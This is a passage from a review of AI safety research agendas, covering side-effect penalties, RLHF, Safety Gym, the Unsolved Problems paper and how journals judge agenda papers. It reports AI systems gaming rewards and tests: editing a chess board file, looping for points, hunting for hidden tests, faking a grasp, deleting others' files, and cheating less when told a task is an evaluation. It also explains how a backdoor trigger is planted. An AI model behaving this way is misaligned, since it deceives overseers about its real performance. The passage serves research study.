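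Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box environment has 100 states. Pushing the box into the corner puts 40 of them out of reach, so d is 0.4. Pushing it sideways puts 5 out of reach, so d is 0.05. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, for the push, the short route scores 45 − 4 = 41 and the detour scores 43 − 0.5 = 42.5. The agent now prefers the detour, even though no one programmed in a rule about boxes or corners.

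In the experiments, agents with this penalty came close to the best possible performance on the box task. Agents without a penalty pushed the box into the corner, as did agents with an older measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. The older measure penalised both routes equally because the sideways push also fails that test. When the agent pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box.

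Krakovna and colleagues got these results by trying eight values of β and keeping the one with the best hidden performance, a score that no designer has outside a test. They acknowledged that the exact calculation is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states. Inaction is also difficult to define. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty measured against inaction would ignore coffee that the agent spills in the car.

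*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quoted *Concrete Problems* at length as its motivation and generalised the measure. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. These goals can be random, and in one environment five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that actions such as breaking a vase affect many unrelated goals at once. The paper also rejected empowerment, a measure considered in *Concrete Problems*, because empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

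The topic seems to have stayed small, though *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to attainable utility preservation. It replaces the method's hand-picked penalty strength with one that adjusts during use, to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This addresses the same kind of weakness that the choice of β had in 2018.

### Learning from human preferences

Scalable oversight had a much greater practical effect. Amodei and colleagues had suggested showing an agent its reward in only 10% of episodes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed the reward altogether and had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

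The method repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns to maximise a predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the choices so far.

The reward model turns choices into numbers by assuming that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the predicted totals for the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

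exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If people choose the second clip more often than predicted, training lowers the model's estimate for the first or raises its estimate for the second.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the standard algorithm on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each experiment took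 between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, and it isn't clear how to write one. For the Atari games, computing cost about $25 per run and human labour about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further reducing the amount of feedback needed would bring diminishing returns.

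They also found reward hacking in their own system. In one ablation, a program with access to the true score replaced the human judges and made all its judgments at the start of training instead of throughout. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it volleyed indefinitely. Continued feedback corrected this kind of mistake.

Christiano and Amodei had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, but the new paper is not framed as a response to that agenda. It cites *Concrete Problems* twice, once alongside Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell for the general worry about misaligned objectives, and once for the odd behaviour in Pong. It credits earlier research on learning from preferences for its method, particularly work by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and their colleagues. The agenda may have helped direct its authors' own work, but the citations alone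 don't show that it changed anyone else's.

The experiments were also in a form that reviewers could judge. Christiano and colleagues compared their method with training on the true reward and with simulated feedback, and ran six ablations. NeurIPS published the paper in 2017. The paper had flaws by the usual standards, since each result with human feedback came from a single run and one author supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks.

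The approach got its own benchmark, *B-Pref* (2021), and later became a standard way to train language models. Researchers catalogued its problems in 2023.

### Safe exploration and distributional shift

In 2016, researchers already had a substantial literature on safe exploration but no common test for it. In 2019, OpenAI announced *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments in which a robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The obstacles include fragile objects called vases.

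In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe 18 environments with hazards and nine without. The nine are for checking whether an algorithm can do the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, as Amodei and colleagues had proposed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for a test in which an agent moves a block while avoiding vases.

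Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer of a self-driving car might give it a reward for each trip and a penalty for each collision. If the penalty is too low, the car drives recklessly, and if it is too high, the car may learn nothing. In the constrained version, the designer sets a limit on the collision rate. Some algorithms, called Lagrangian methods, then raise the penalty while the rate is above the limit and lower it when the rate falls below.

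Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms and averaged the results over the 18 environments and three random seeds. They scaled the scores so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, gets 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Task score | Excess harm after training | Harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
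| PPO with adjustable fine | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjustable fine | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The adjustable penalty eliminated nearly all the excess harm but reduced the task score by at least two thirds. It was also much better at meeting the safety limit than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that Joshua Achiam had co-developed two years earlier. This comparison, made possible by a shared benchmark, overturned a previous result.

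Ray and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* for safe exploration, but it is the last of five sources, the earliest of which is from 2008. The mathematical framework they use dates from 1999. Amodei co-wrote both papers, which is a stronger link between them than the citation. The subfield kept growing, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both the gridworlds and Safety Gym among the standard benchmarks.

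Distributional shift likewise had its own literature before 2016, so later progress is hard to attribute to the agenda. The problem also persists in systems newer than the algorithms of 2017. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. In the lava world, where the maximum score is about 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and the best model averaged −7. GPT-5-mini sometimes misjudged whether it was level with the gap in the lava, so part of its failure was due to poor spatial reasoning.

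### Reward hacking in models of 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is now the most visible of the five problems, because language models do it in ordinary work. Developers often train coding models by running tests on the code the models write and rewarding code that passes. A model can earn this reward by solving the coding task or by finding a way around the tests.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs.

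Çağatan and Zhao found similar behaviour in the gridworlds. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect points, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. On the box task, it averaged 41.2 points of reward but 34.8 of performance. The penalty for a misplaced box is at most 10 points, so the model must have left the box in a bad position in well over half of the episodes.

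The prompts in this study did not state the task, so some failures may have resulted from missing instructions. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps of the boat race, its performance rose from −9 to 22, still about half the maximum. They also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between reward and performance.

Coding agents can cheat in more elaborate ways. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes models that searched a project's history for the solution and, if it wasn't there, looked through the rest of the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Another group planted loopholes in 89 coding tasks so that software could detect cheating automatically, and released the tasks as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). These loopholes are close to the "trip wire" that Amodei and colleagues suggested ten years earlier.

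The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Gray Swan defines reward hacking more broadly than *Concrete Problems* does. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Amodei and colleagues would have called that a negative side effect, like the broken vase. Negative side effects may therefore be more common in current systems than the small literature under that name suggests.

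A low cheating rate on a test can also mean that the model recognises the test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark with planted loopholes, against about 30% for the next-best model. But in one environment, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence barely affected the previous version. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. If the result holds up, it is a real case of the absent-supervisor problem from 2017, in which an agent behaves well only when supervised.

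These rates come from tasks with different opportunities to cheat, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining them into one figure. They still suggest that some developers have made cheating rare on particular tests, but nobody has shown that the problem is solved.

### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

By 2019 there was enough research on these problems for a workshop at ICLR. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), one of the workshop's main aims was to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. The programme put reward hacking and side effects under the same heading as fairness, a topic *Concrete Problems* had left to other researchers.

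A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) questioned the framework itself in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which re-examined three of the five problems using real cases involving Uber, Tesla, Netflix and IBM's Watson. They agreed that the existing vocabulary describes a range of the failures that occur in practice, but objected that it treats an accident as a system departing from its designer's intent. They argued that researchers need "an expanded socio-technical framing", one that includes the people and organisations around the software, to understand why systems and their safety mechanisms fail or succeed.

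In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a failure that fits the 2016 list reasonably well. It also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber supervised its drivers inadequately, faults that a better objective function would not have corrected.

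The best reply is that Amodei and colleagues wanted to give machine learning researchers something to work on, not a complete theory of accidents. Olah described the aim as developing "practical approaches for engineering AI systems". Raji and Dobbe's cases show that technical work is insufficient, but a car maker still needs software that recognises pedestrians, however well it supervises its drivers. The cases don't show that the five problems are the wrong technical ones.

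That reply is weaker where a technical method depends on a decision that engineers can't make alone. In Safety Gym, for example, Ray and colleagues justified their use of constraints by pointing to established practice in system safety, the engineering discipline that studies hazards in whole systems such as aircraft. But they left the limit on harm to "the human designer of the system". For a self-driving car, someone has to choose an acceptable number of collisions, and the people who might be hit have an interest in who chooses and how. Neither the experiments of 2017 to 2019 nor the list that inspired some of them addressed that question.

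Raji and Dobbe presented their criticism in 2020 at an ICLR workshop on machine learning in real life, but it did not appear on arXiv until January 2024. Like the agenda it criticises, it reports no experiments. Dobbe later widened the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the risks of advanced AI.

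## 2021 to 2023: Unsolved Problems in ML Safety and the workshop route

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) five years later. The paper describes twelve problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety covers the institutions and computer networks around a machine learning system, so it includes some of what Raji and Dobbe had found missing from *Concrete Problems*.

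### Why large models prompted a new list

*Concrete Problems* had drawn most of its examples from robots and game-playing agents. By 2021 the most striking systems were large models trained on text and images from the internet, and some had abilities their designers hadn't planned. Larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do arithmetic without being trained specifically for it. Users of one image model discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video game engine) to a request made the pictures much better. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that developers will struggle to deploy a model safely if they don't know what it can do.

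Large models also created new openings for attackers. Developers were collecting training data from the web without checking it, so outsiders could plant harmful examples. Many products used the same underlying model, so if it was compromised, they could all inherit the flaw.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that safety research had to start early, citing an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also warned that competition leads companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Both arguments rely on analogy. The 75% figure comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, and the paper could not have tested by experiment whether it holds for machine learning.

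### The four areas

Robustness research aims to build systems that withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to obey stop signs but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, and even petabytes of driving data had not covered them all. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested benchmarks with simulated rare events and with changes severe enough to cause large drops in accuracy.

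Most research on attacks used a simplified problem, in which the attacker may change an input x to x′ only if

‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

Under an ℓ∞ constraint, no pixel in an image may change by more than a small amount ε. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against concentrating too heavily on any one simplification. A malware writer only needs to get a program past the detector, even if it doesn't look almost identical to a harmless one. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

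Monitoring research helps human operators notice danger. It includes detecting unusual inputs, a task at which detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as abnormal. It also includes calibration. When a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted language models to attach calibrated confidence to whole paragraphs and to assert only what they believe, because the models of the time gave fluent explanations that were entirely made up.

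*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines alignment as building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Much of the difficulty is that wellbeing is harder to measure than clicks. The paper's most useful technical suggestion concerns reward hacking, which it calls proxy gaming. If a neural network supplies the reward, training a second network to maximise that reward pushes it to find inputs that the first one overrates, much as an attacker would. Researchers could therefore apply methods from adversarial robustness to reward models and test them regularly for loopholes. The paper also proposes a much more distant goal of building systems that can do moral philosophy, starting with questions from the philosophy olympiad.

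For systemic safety, which the abstract calls external safety, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using machine learning to detect intruders and repair insecure code, because an attacker could otherwise take over a well-behaved model through the software around it. They also proposed forecasting tools for political leaders and military command centres. They argued that misunderstandings during the Cold War brought the world close to catastrophe even though nuclear weapons were a dependable technology. Researchers could test a forecasting model by giving it only the data available before a historical event and checking whether it predicts the event.

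The paper describes this last approach as speculative and says that policy work will also be necessary. Because most of its expected readers were technical researchers, the section still concentrates on empirical machine learning, and nothing in it would have changed how Uber supervised its safety drivers.

### One direction in detail: backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only in circumstances an attacker has chosen. In the paper's example, a facial recognition system that controls entry to a building admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

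To create the backdoor, the attacker could post photographs of many people wearing the same unusual brooch, all labelled with one employee's name. A system trained on those pictures may learn to treat the brooch as that employee's face. An ordinary test would miss the problem, because a clean system and a backdoored one could both score 99% if nobody in the 10,000 test photographs wears the brooch.

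Hendrycks and colleagues suggested defending against backdoors by finding the poisoned data before training, detecting the backdoor in a finished model, or removing it. To test a detector, researchers would implant backdoors themselves. Suppose they train 500 clean models and 500 with backdoors. A detector that flags 400 of the backdoored models and 50 of the clean ones catches 80% of the backdoored models, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Another team then designs backdoors to evade that detector, and its developers try to improve it. At this point the research direction has become a benchmark, as research on side effects did with the gridworlds.

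NeurIPS hosted a contest along these lines, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in 2022 and 2023 (a "trojan" is a backdoor). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, helped host the second one, which more than 125 teams entered. The contest therefore looks more like an author pursuing his own proposal than independent uptake, though the turnout shows that other people were willing to work on the problem.

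### What changed from the 2016 list

Hendrycks and colleagues described *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. The paper renamed three of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and did not give the other two their own headings.

| Problem in 2016 | Closest counterpart in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Proxy gaming |
| Negative side effects | Unintended consequences |
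| Distributional shift | Rare events, calibration and anomaly detection |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; a few suggestions for checking statements that people can't verify quickly |
| Safe exploration | No heading; a brief suggestion that systems learn to obey constraints |

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" surprisingly leaves out scalable oversight, even though learning from human preferences had been the most successful line of work related to the 2016 list. Hendrycks and colleagues said they were concentrating on unsolved problems, but neither scalable oversight nor safe exploration had been solved.

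The largest addition in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was deliberate attacks and misuse, which *Concrete Problems* had left to other researchers. The 2021 paper covers them under adversarial robustness, backdoors, anomaly detection and cybersecurity. It also added honesty and unexpected capabilities, both of which came from experience with large language models.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* covers more topics than the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it gives a newcomer less to start with. A student reading the 2016 paper could begin with the pole-balancing task. Most of the 2021 suggestions are broader, such as creating environments in which a model's outputs change its surroundings.

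An appendix partly makes up for this by rating each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness got the lowest score for neglectedness because it was one of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Unintended consequences, the successor to side effects, got the highest score for neglectedness and the lowest for tractability, which fits the small literature on side effects that followed *Concrete Problems*. The ratings are Hendrycks and colleagues' own judgements, which they called a rough sketch.

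### Publication and intended readers

*Unsolved Problems* has remained a preprint. Its authors posted it on arXiv in September 2021 and last revised it in June 2022. There is no known record of a submission to a conference or journal, or of a rejection. The authors thanked 18 people for feedback, twice as many as in *Concrete Problems*. CAIS lists the paper under "Conceptual Research" in *AI Safety Research*, a list of its own work.

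A month after *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was released, Hendrycks summarised parts of it in *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), an article for AIhub, a website about AI research. He covered robustness, monitoring and alignment but left out systemic safety, the area furthest from ordinary machine learning.

The paper also omits a full discussion of existential risks, which are risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In a later post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained that the paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive" to such a discussion. The post covers many of the same problems with existential risk in mind.

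*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for honest models so that human monitors can judge when to trust them. The post's main concern about honesty is instead that a model could deceive people about its plans until they can no longer stop it. The post also adds problems, such as discouraging models from gaining more power than they need, and lists criticisms of each problem.

Amodei had made a similar choice in 2016, when he looked for present-day problems that would lead researchers towards the distant ones. The approach has a drawback in an agenda paper, because readers must judge the paper mostly by the reasons it gives, and readers in 2021 saw only part of why Hendrycks thought honesty mattered. But the published reason is sound by itself, and a researcher who accepts only that one can still do the work.

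### A workshop and a course

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 took its structure directly from *Unsolved Problems*. In their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers called for work on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and referred readers to the paper for an overview. They offered $50,000 in prizes for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. Existential risk had seemed too much for academic readers in 2021, and the organisers believed that no earlier workshop at a leading machine learning conference had discussed it so explicitly.

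The workshop accepted papers with and without experiments. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter from that week, describes one paper that called for research on the alignment of systems that keep learning and whose goals change. Another set out a model of alignment at the level of countries, companies and individuals, with content policy as its case study. Among the experimental papers, one traced how a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence, and another found that debate did not help people answer questions better.

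The paper also led to teaching material. Hendrycks, posting on a forum as Dan H, wrote that the paper was dense for newcomers and that he was finishing a course to expand on its problems. The paper is also in the references of *Single Agent Safety*, a chapter of his textbook on AI safety. Both links to the paper are explicit, but they come from Hendrycks himself.

### How workshop review works

NeurIPS has central rules for workshops but leaves most decisions about papers to each workshop's organisers. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues describe workshops as a venue for "work in progress and future directions". They ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews without anyone reading more than three papers. They encourage submissions of varying lengths and set no standard of evidence.

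Workshop review can be very quick. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) recommended a maximum of six pages, closed submissions on 5 October and promised decisions by 23 October. In 18 days, reviewers can decide whether a six-page argument deserves discussion, but they have little time to request a new experiment and wait for the result.

Accepting a weak paper also does less harm at a workshop than in the main track. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so they don't appear in the conference proceedings, and a paper whose argument turns out to be weak has only taken up a poster slot. A reviewer can reasonably accept a paper because attendees will want to argue about it.

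Researchers who submit a conceptual paper to a workshop get reviews, a chance to present it and an audience already interested in the subject, and can still publish it elsewhere. But later readers may find little record of how reviewers judged the paper. Zamzmi and colleagues leave organisers to decide whether accepted papers will be available online. Readers who see a workshop acceptance on a CV can't tell whether reviewers checked the paper's reasoning or simply thought it suited the theme.

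Looser rules don't mean that workshops fill up with agendas. Krakovna reported that the Safe ML workshop at ICLR in 2019 accepted 35 papers:

| Subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

At least one of the five papers on long-term safety had no machine learning method. *Regulatory markets for AI safety*, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments oversee a market of private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services. The other four papers introduced or tested algorithms, or demonstrated a failure. Half of the submissions on near-term safety were about adversarial examples, already a popular topic with established tests, so the selection largely reflected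 what people were working on.

An agenda can also enter a conference as the plan for a workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to list the problems they want solved and explain why those problems matter, much as an agenda paper does. In 2022, *Unsolved Problems* served as the plan and background reading for the workshop, and other people submitted the experiments.

The workshop route has become much more competitive. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals (59%) for 2022, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* by Sedghi, Lin and colleagues. For December 2026, it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (22%). That is lower than ICLR's recent acceptance rate for papers, though proposals and papers are very different. Reviewers judge proposals on criteria such as originality, likely impact, speakers and logistics. A proposal doesn't need experimental results, but experienced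 organisers and well-known speakers help, and a newcomer with a good list of problems may have neither.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. Some of the wording in the opening of NSF's description is nearly the same as that of *Unsolved Problems*, though the opening cites no source.

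| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | NSF (2023) |
|---|---|
| "rapidly increasing in size" | "rapidly increase in size" |
| "acquiring new capabilities" | "acquire new capabilities" |
| "deployed in high-stakes settings" | "deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| "beyond just accuracy, speed, and scalability" | "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |

NSF also said that systems must be robust to extreme events and that people must monitor them for unsafe behaviour, which matches the paper's areas of robustness and monitoring. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show how the words reached NSF. Staff there may have read the paper, or someone close to its authors may have helped with the call. Fellowships from NSF and Open Philanthropy had supported Hendrycks's work on the paper.

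Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million for the programme. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, which went to 11 projects according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. One project was to develop safe systems using distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the range of rewards an action may bring instead of only the average.

According to the programme text on Granted AI, a grants database, NSF required these projects to provide "rigorous evidence" for any claim that a system satisfied a safety specification. The evidence had to be analysis supported by experiments, mathematical proof or both.

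## 2022 to 2026: journal publication and Open Problems in RLHF

The National Science Foundation asked the projects it funded for rigorous evidence, but *Unsolved Problems* was a preprint and never had to pass peer review. A journal that publishes an agenda paper has to decide what counts as evidence for a list of problems. TMLR, which opened for submissions in March 2022, faced that decision in 2023, when 32 researchers submitted a long paper on the flaws of RLHF.

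### From submission to decision

TMLR takes submissions for most of the year instead of setting an annual deadline. Its process, as described in TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* and TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, has five steps:

1. The authors upload an anonymous version of the paper to OpenReview, a public reviewing website, and recommend an action editor, whose job is similar to that of an area chair at a conference.
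2. The action editor can reject the paper immediately if it is out of scope or unlikely to meet TMLR's criteria.
3. Otherwise the paper becomes public, and the editor assigns at least three reviewers. They have two weeks to write their reviews, or four if the main text is longer than 12 pages.
4. Once all the reviews are in, the authors reply and revise the paper. This discussion lasts two to four weeks, and the authors can upload as many revisions as they need.
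5. The reviewers make their recommendations, and the editor accepts the paper, accepts it with minor revisions or rejects it.

TMLR reviewers give no score or recommendation until two weeks after the third review arrives, so that they keep an open mind while they talk to the authors. At ICLR, reviewers score the paper first, and the authors then try to change the score.

The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median time from submission to decision of 97 days for conference-length papers and 113 days for longer ones. NeurIPS took 126 days that year. TMLR authors therefore have time to run a small experiment or rewrite a weak section.

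TMLR also keeps rejected papers on OpenReview, unless an editor turned them away before review, so anyone can read the reviews of a rejected agenda paper.

### Evidence without novelty

The action editor bases the decision on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the first criterion is more important.

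TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". Reviewers must not reject a paper because its method falls short of the best benchmark score or is too similar to earlier methods. If they can't tell whether anyone would be interested in a paper, they should assume that someone would. These rules rule out the complaint that lowered scores most in Kargaran and colleagues' study of ICLR.

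TMLR still rejects some papers. A student's report that merely re-runs a published experiment may interest nobody outside the class, and authors who wrongly say their idea is new have made an unsupported claim. But an honest, modest paper can get in. In 2024 TMLR accepted 69% of the submissions that reached a decision after review, or 51% counting papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected before review. ICLR accepts a little over 30%.

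When the evidence falls short of a claim, reviewers often ask for more experiments. TMLR tells them that authors can instead "adjust (reduce) their claims", which is its most useful rule for an agenda paper.

The invented paper on reward hacking lacked an ablation and a comparison with an older technique. At TMLR, for example, its authors could keep the experiment as it is and narrow their claims. They would report that in one training run, on 500 questions they wrote themselves, five reward models and a length penalty together reduced long, wrong answers by 12 percentage points. They would no longer claim that the method beats existing ones or that the five reward models caused the reduction.

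The paper's claims would then be fully supported even without experiments. The paper would also be less interesting, and a reviewer could reasonably wonder who would want to read it, but reviewers are supposed to give authors the benefit of the doubt on that question.

Researchers writing an agenda can do the same. A careful reading of the literature is enough to support "we found no method that solves this problem, and these four attempts failed for the following reasons", whereas "nobody can solve this problem with current methods" is hard to support.

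### Surveys that suggest new problems

TMLR lists nine kinds of paper it invites. Most are ordinary research, such as new algorithms "with sound empirical validation" or studies that reproduce earlier results. An agenda fits best under the ninth, which covers surveys that draw connections, point out trends and "suggest new problems in an area".

TMLR's answer to prospective survey authors joins these aims with "and/or", so a paper's main contribution could be identifying open problems, but it would still have to be a survey. A list of questions with no account of existing research doesn't obviously match any of the nine descriptions. *Concrete Problems* also reviewed earlier research, so it might well have qualified if TMLR had existed in 2016.

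A greater risk for agenda papers is TMLR's rule against accepting papers that make "bold statements unsupported by empirical or rigorous evidence". Agendas tend to make bold statements because their authors want to persuade other people to change what they work on. For example, a TMLR reviewer of *Unsolved Problems* could have accepted that its 75% figure for early safety decisions was true of aircraft but objected to applying it to machine learning.

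Under the rule, evidence can be empirical, meaning based on observation or measurement, or it can be rigorous in another way, as a proof is. Authors don't need to have gathered the evidence themselves, so a survey can meet the rule by citing other people's experiments.

### Certifications and quotas

TMLR doesn't require papers to be important for acceptance, so it uses certifications to mark those its editors think stand out. An action editor can propose a Survey Certification for an "exceptionally thorough or insightful" survey, and at least one editor-in-chief has to approve it. The same procedure applies to the Featured Certification, which is for very high-quality papers that would probably have earned a talk at a leading conference. TMLR asks that a featured paper be well supported with "evidence, theory, or analysis", so experiments are again optional.

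Cho and colleagues report twice as many Survey Certifications in 2024 as in 2023, though the journal itself also grew quickly.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Survey Certifications | 14 | 28 |
| Survey Certifications as a share of papers | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Not every survey receives the certification. According to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, a survey of linear attention (a way for language models to process long texts with less computation) received it in August 2026, while a survey of discrete diffusion models accepted the same month did not.

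TMLR now limits how many papers each author can submit. Each author has a yearly allowance, and every submission uses part of it, even if an editor rejects the paper without review. How much it uses depends on the number of authors. TMLR says its formula is "a bit difficult to interpret", but the published parameters suggest two papers a year for someone who always writes alone and nine for someone who always has eight co-authors. Reviewers and action editors get twice the usual allowance.

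Every author on a paper needs enough submission budget left, so one person who has submitted too many other papers to the journal could hold up an agenda with 30 authors. But the rule seems to use up less of each author's budget on a large team than of a lone author's, and the safety agendas published in TMLR have had large teams.

### Open Problems in RLHF

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 250 papers. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using RLHF to train their chatbots. Casper and colleagues thought that people at these companies knew about many of its flaws, but that little public work had been done to organise them.

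Their paper follows the three steps of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the main model, called the policy. The last step maximises

E[r̂(x) + λ(x)]

Here x is an output from the policy, r̂(x) is the reward the reward model predicts for it, and E is the average over outputs. The term λ(x) is usually a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the initial model. Without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model rates highly.

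Casper and colleagues listed 23 problems and labelled each one tractable or fundamental. Researchers could reasonably hope to solve a tractable problem with better methods within RLHF, but they could overcome a fundamental problem only with a method that is not a form of RLHF. Developers therefore have to avoid fundamental problems or make up for them with other safety measures.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Example |
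|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Evaluators overlook mistakes |
| Reward model | 2 | 3 | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | The model learns the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | The policy produces outputs that the reward model judges badly |

The people who give feedback on a model aren't a random sample of the people who will use it. OpenAI had reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Casper and colleagues called this problem tractable, since a company can recruit different people. They also classed as tractable the problem of evaluators having only partial information. In one case, people watched a two-dimensional picture of a robotic hand and rewarded it for appearing to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the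 camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen.

The form of the feedback causes a problem that is harder to fix. Most developers ask which of two outputs is better, and the answer doesn't show how much better it is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but they notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing.

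If evaluators compare the two many times, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, a reward model that fits these choices must satisfy

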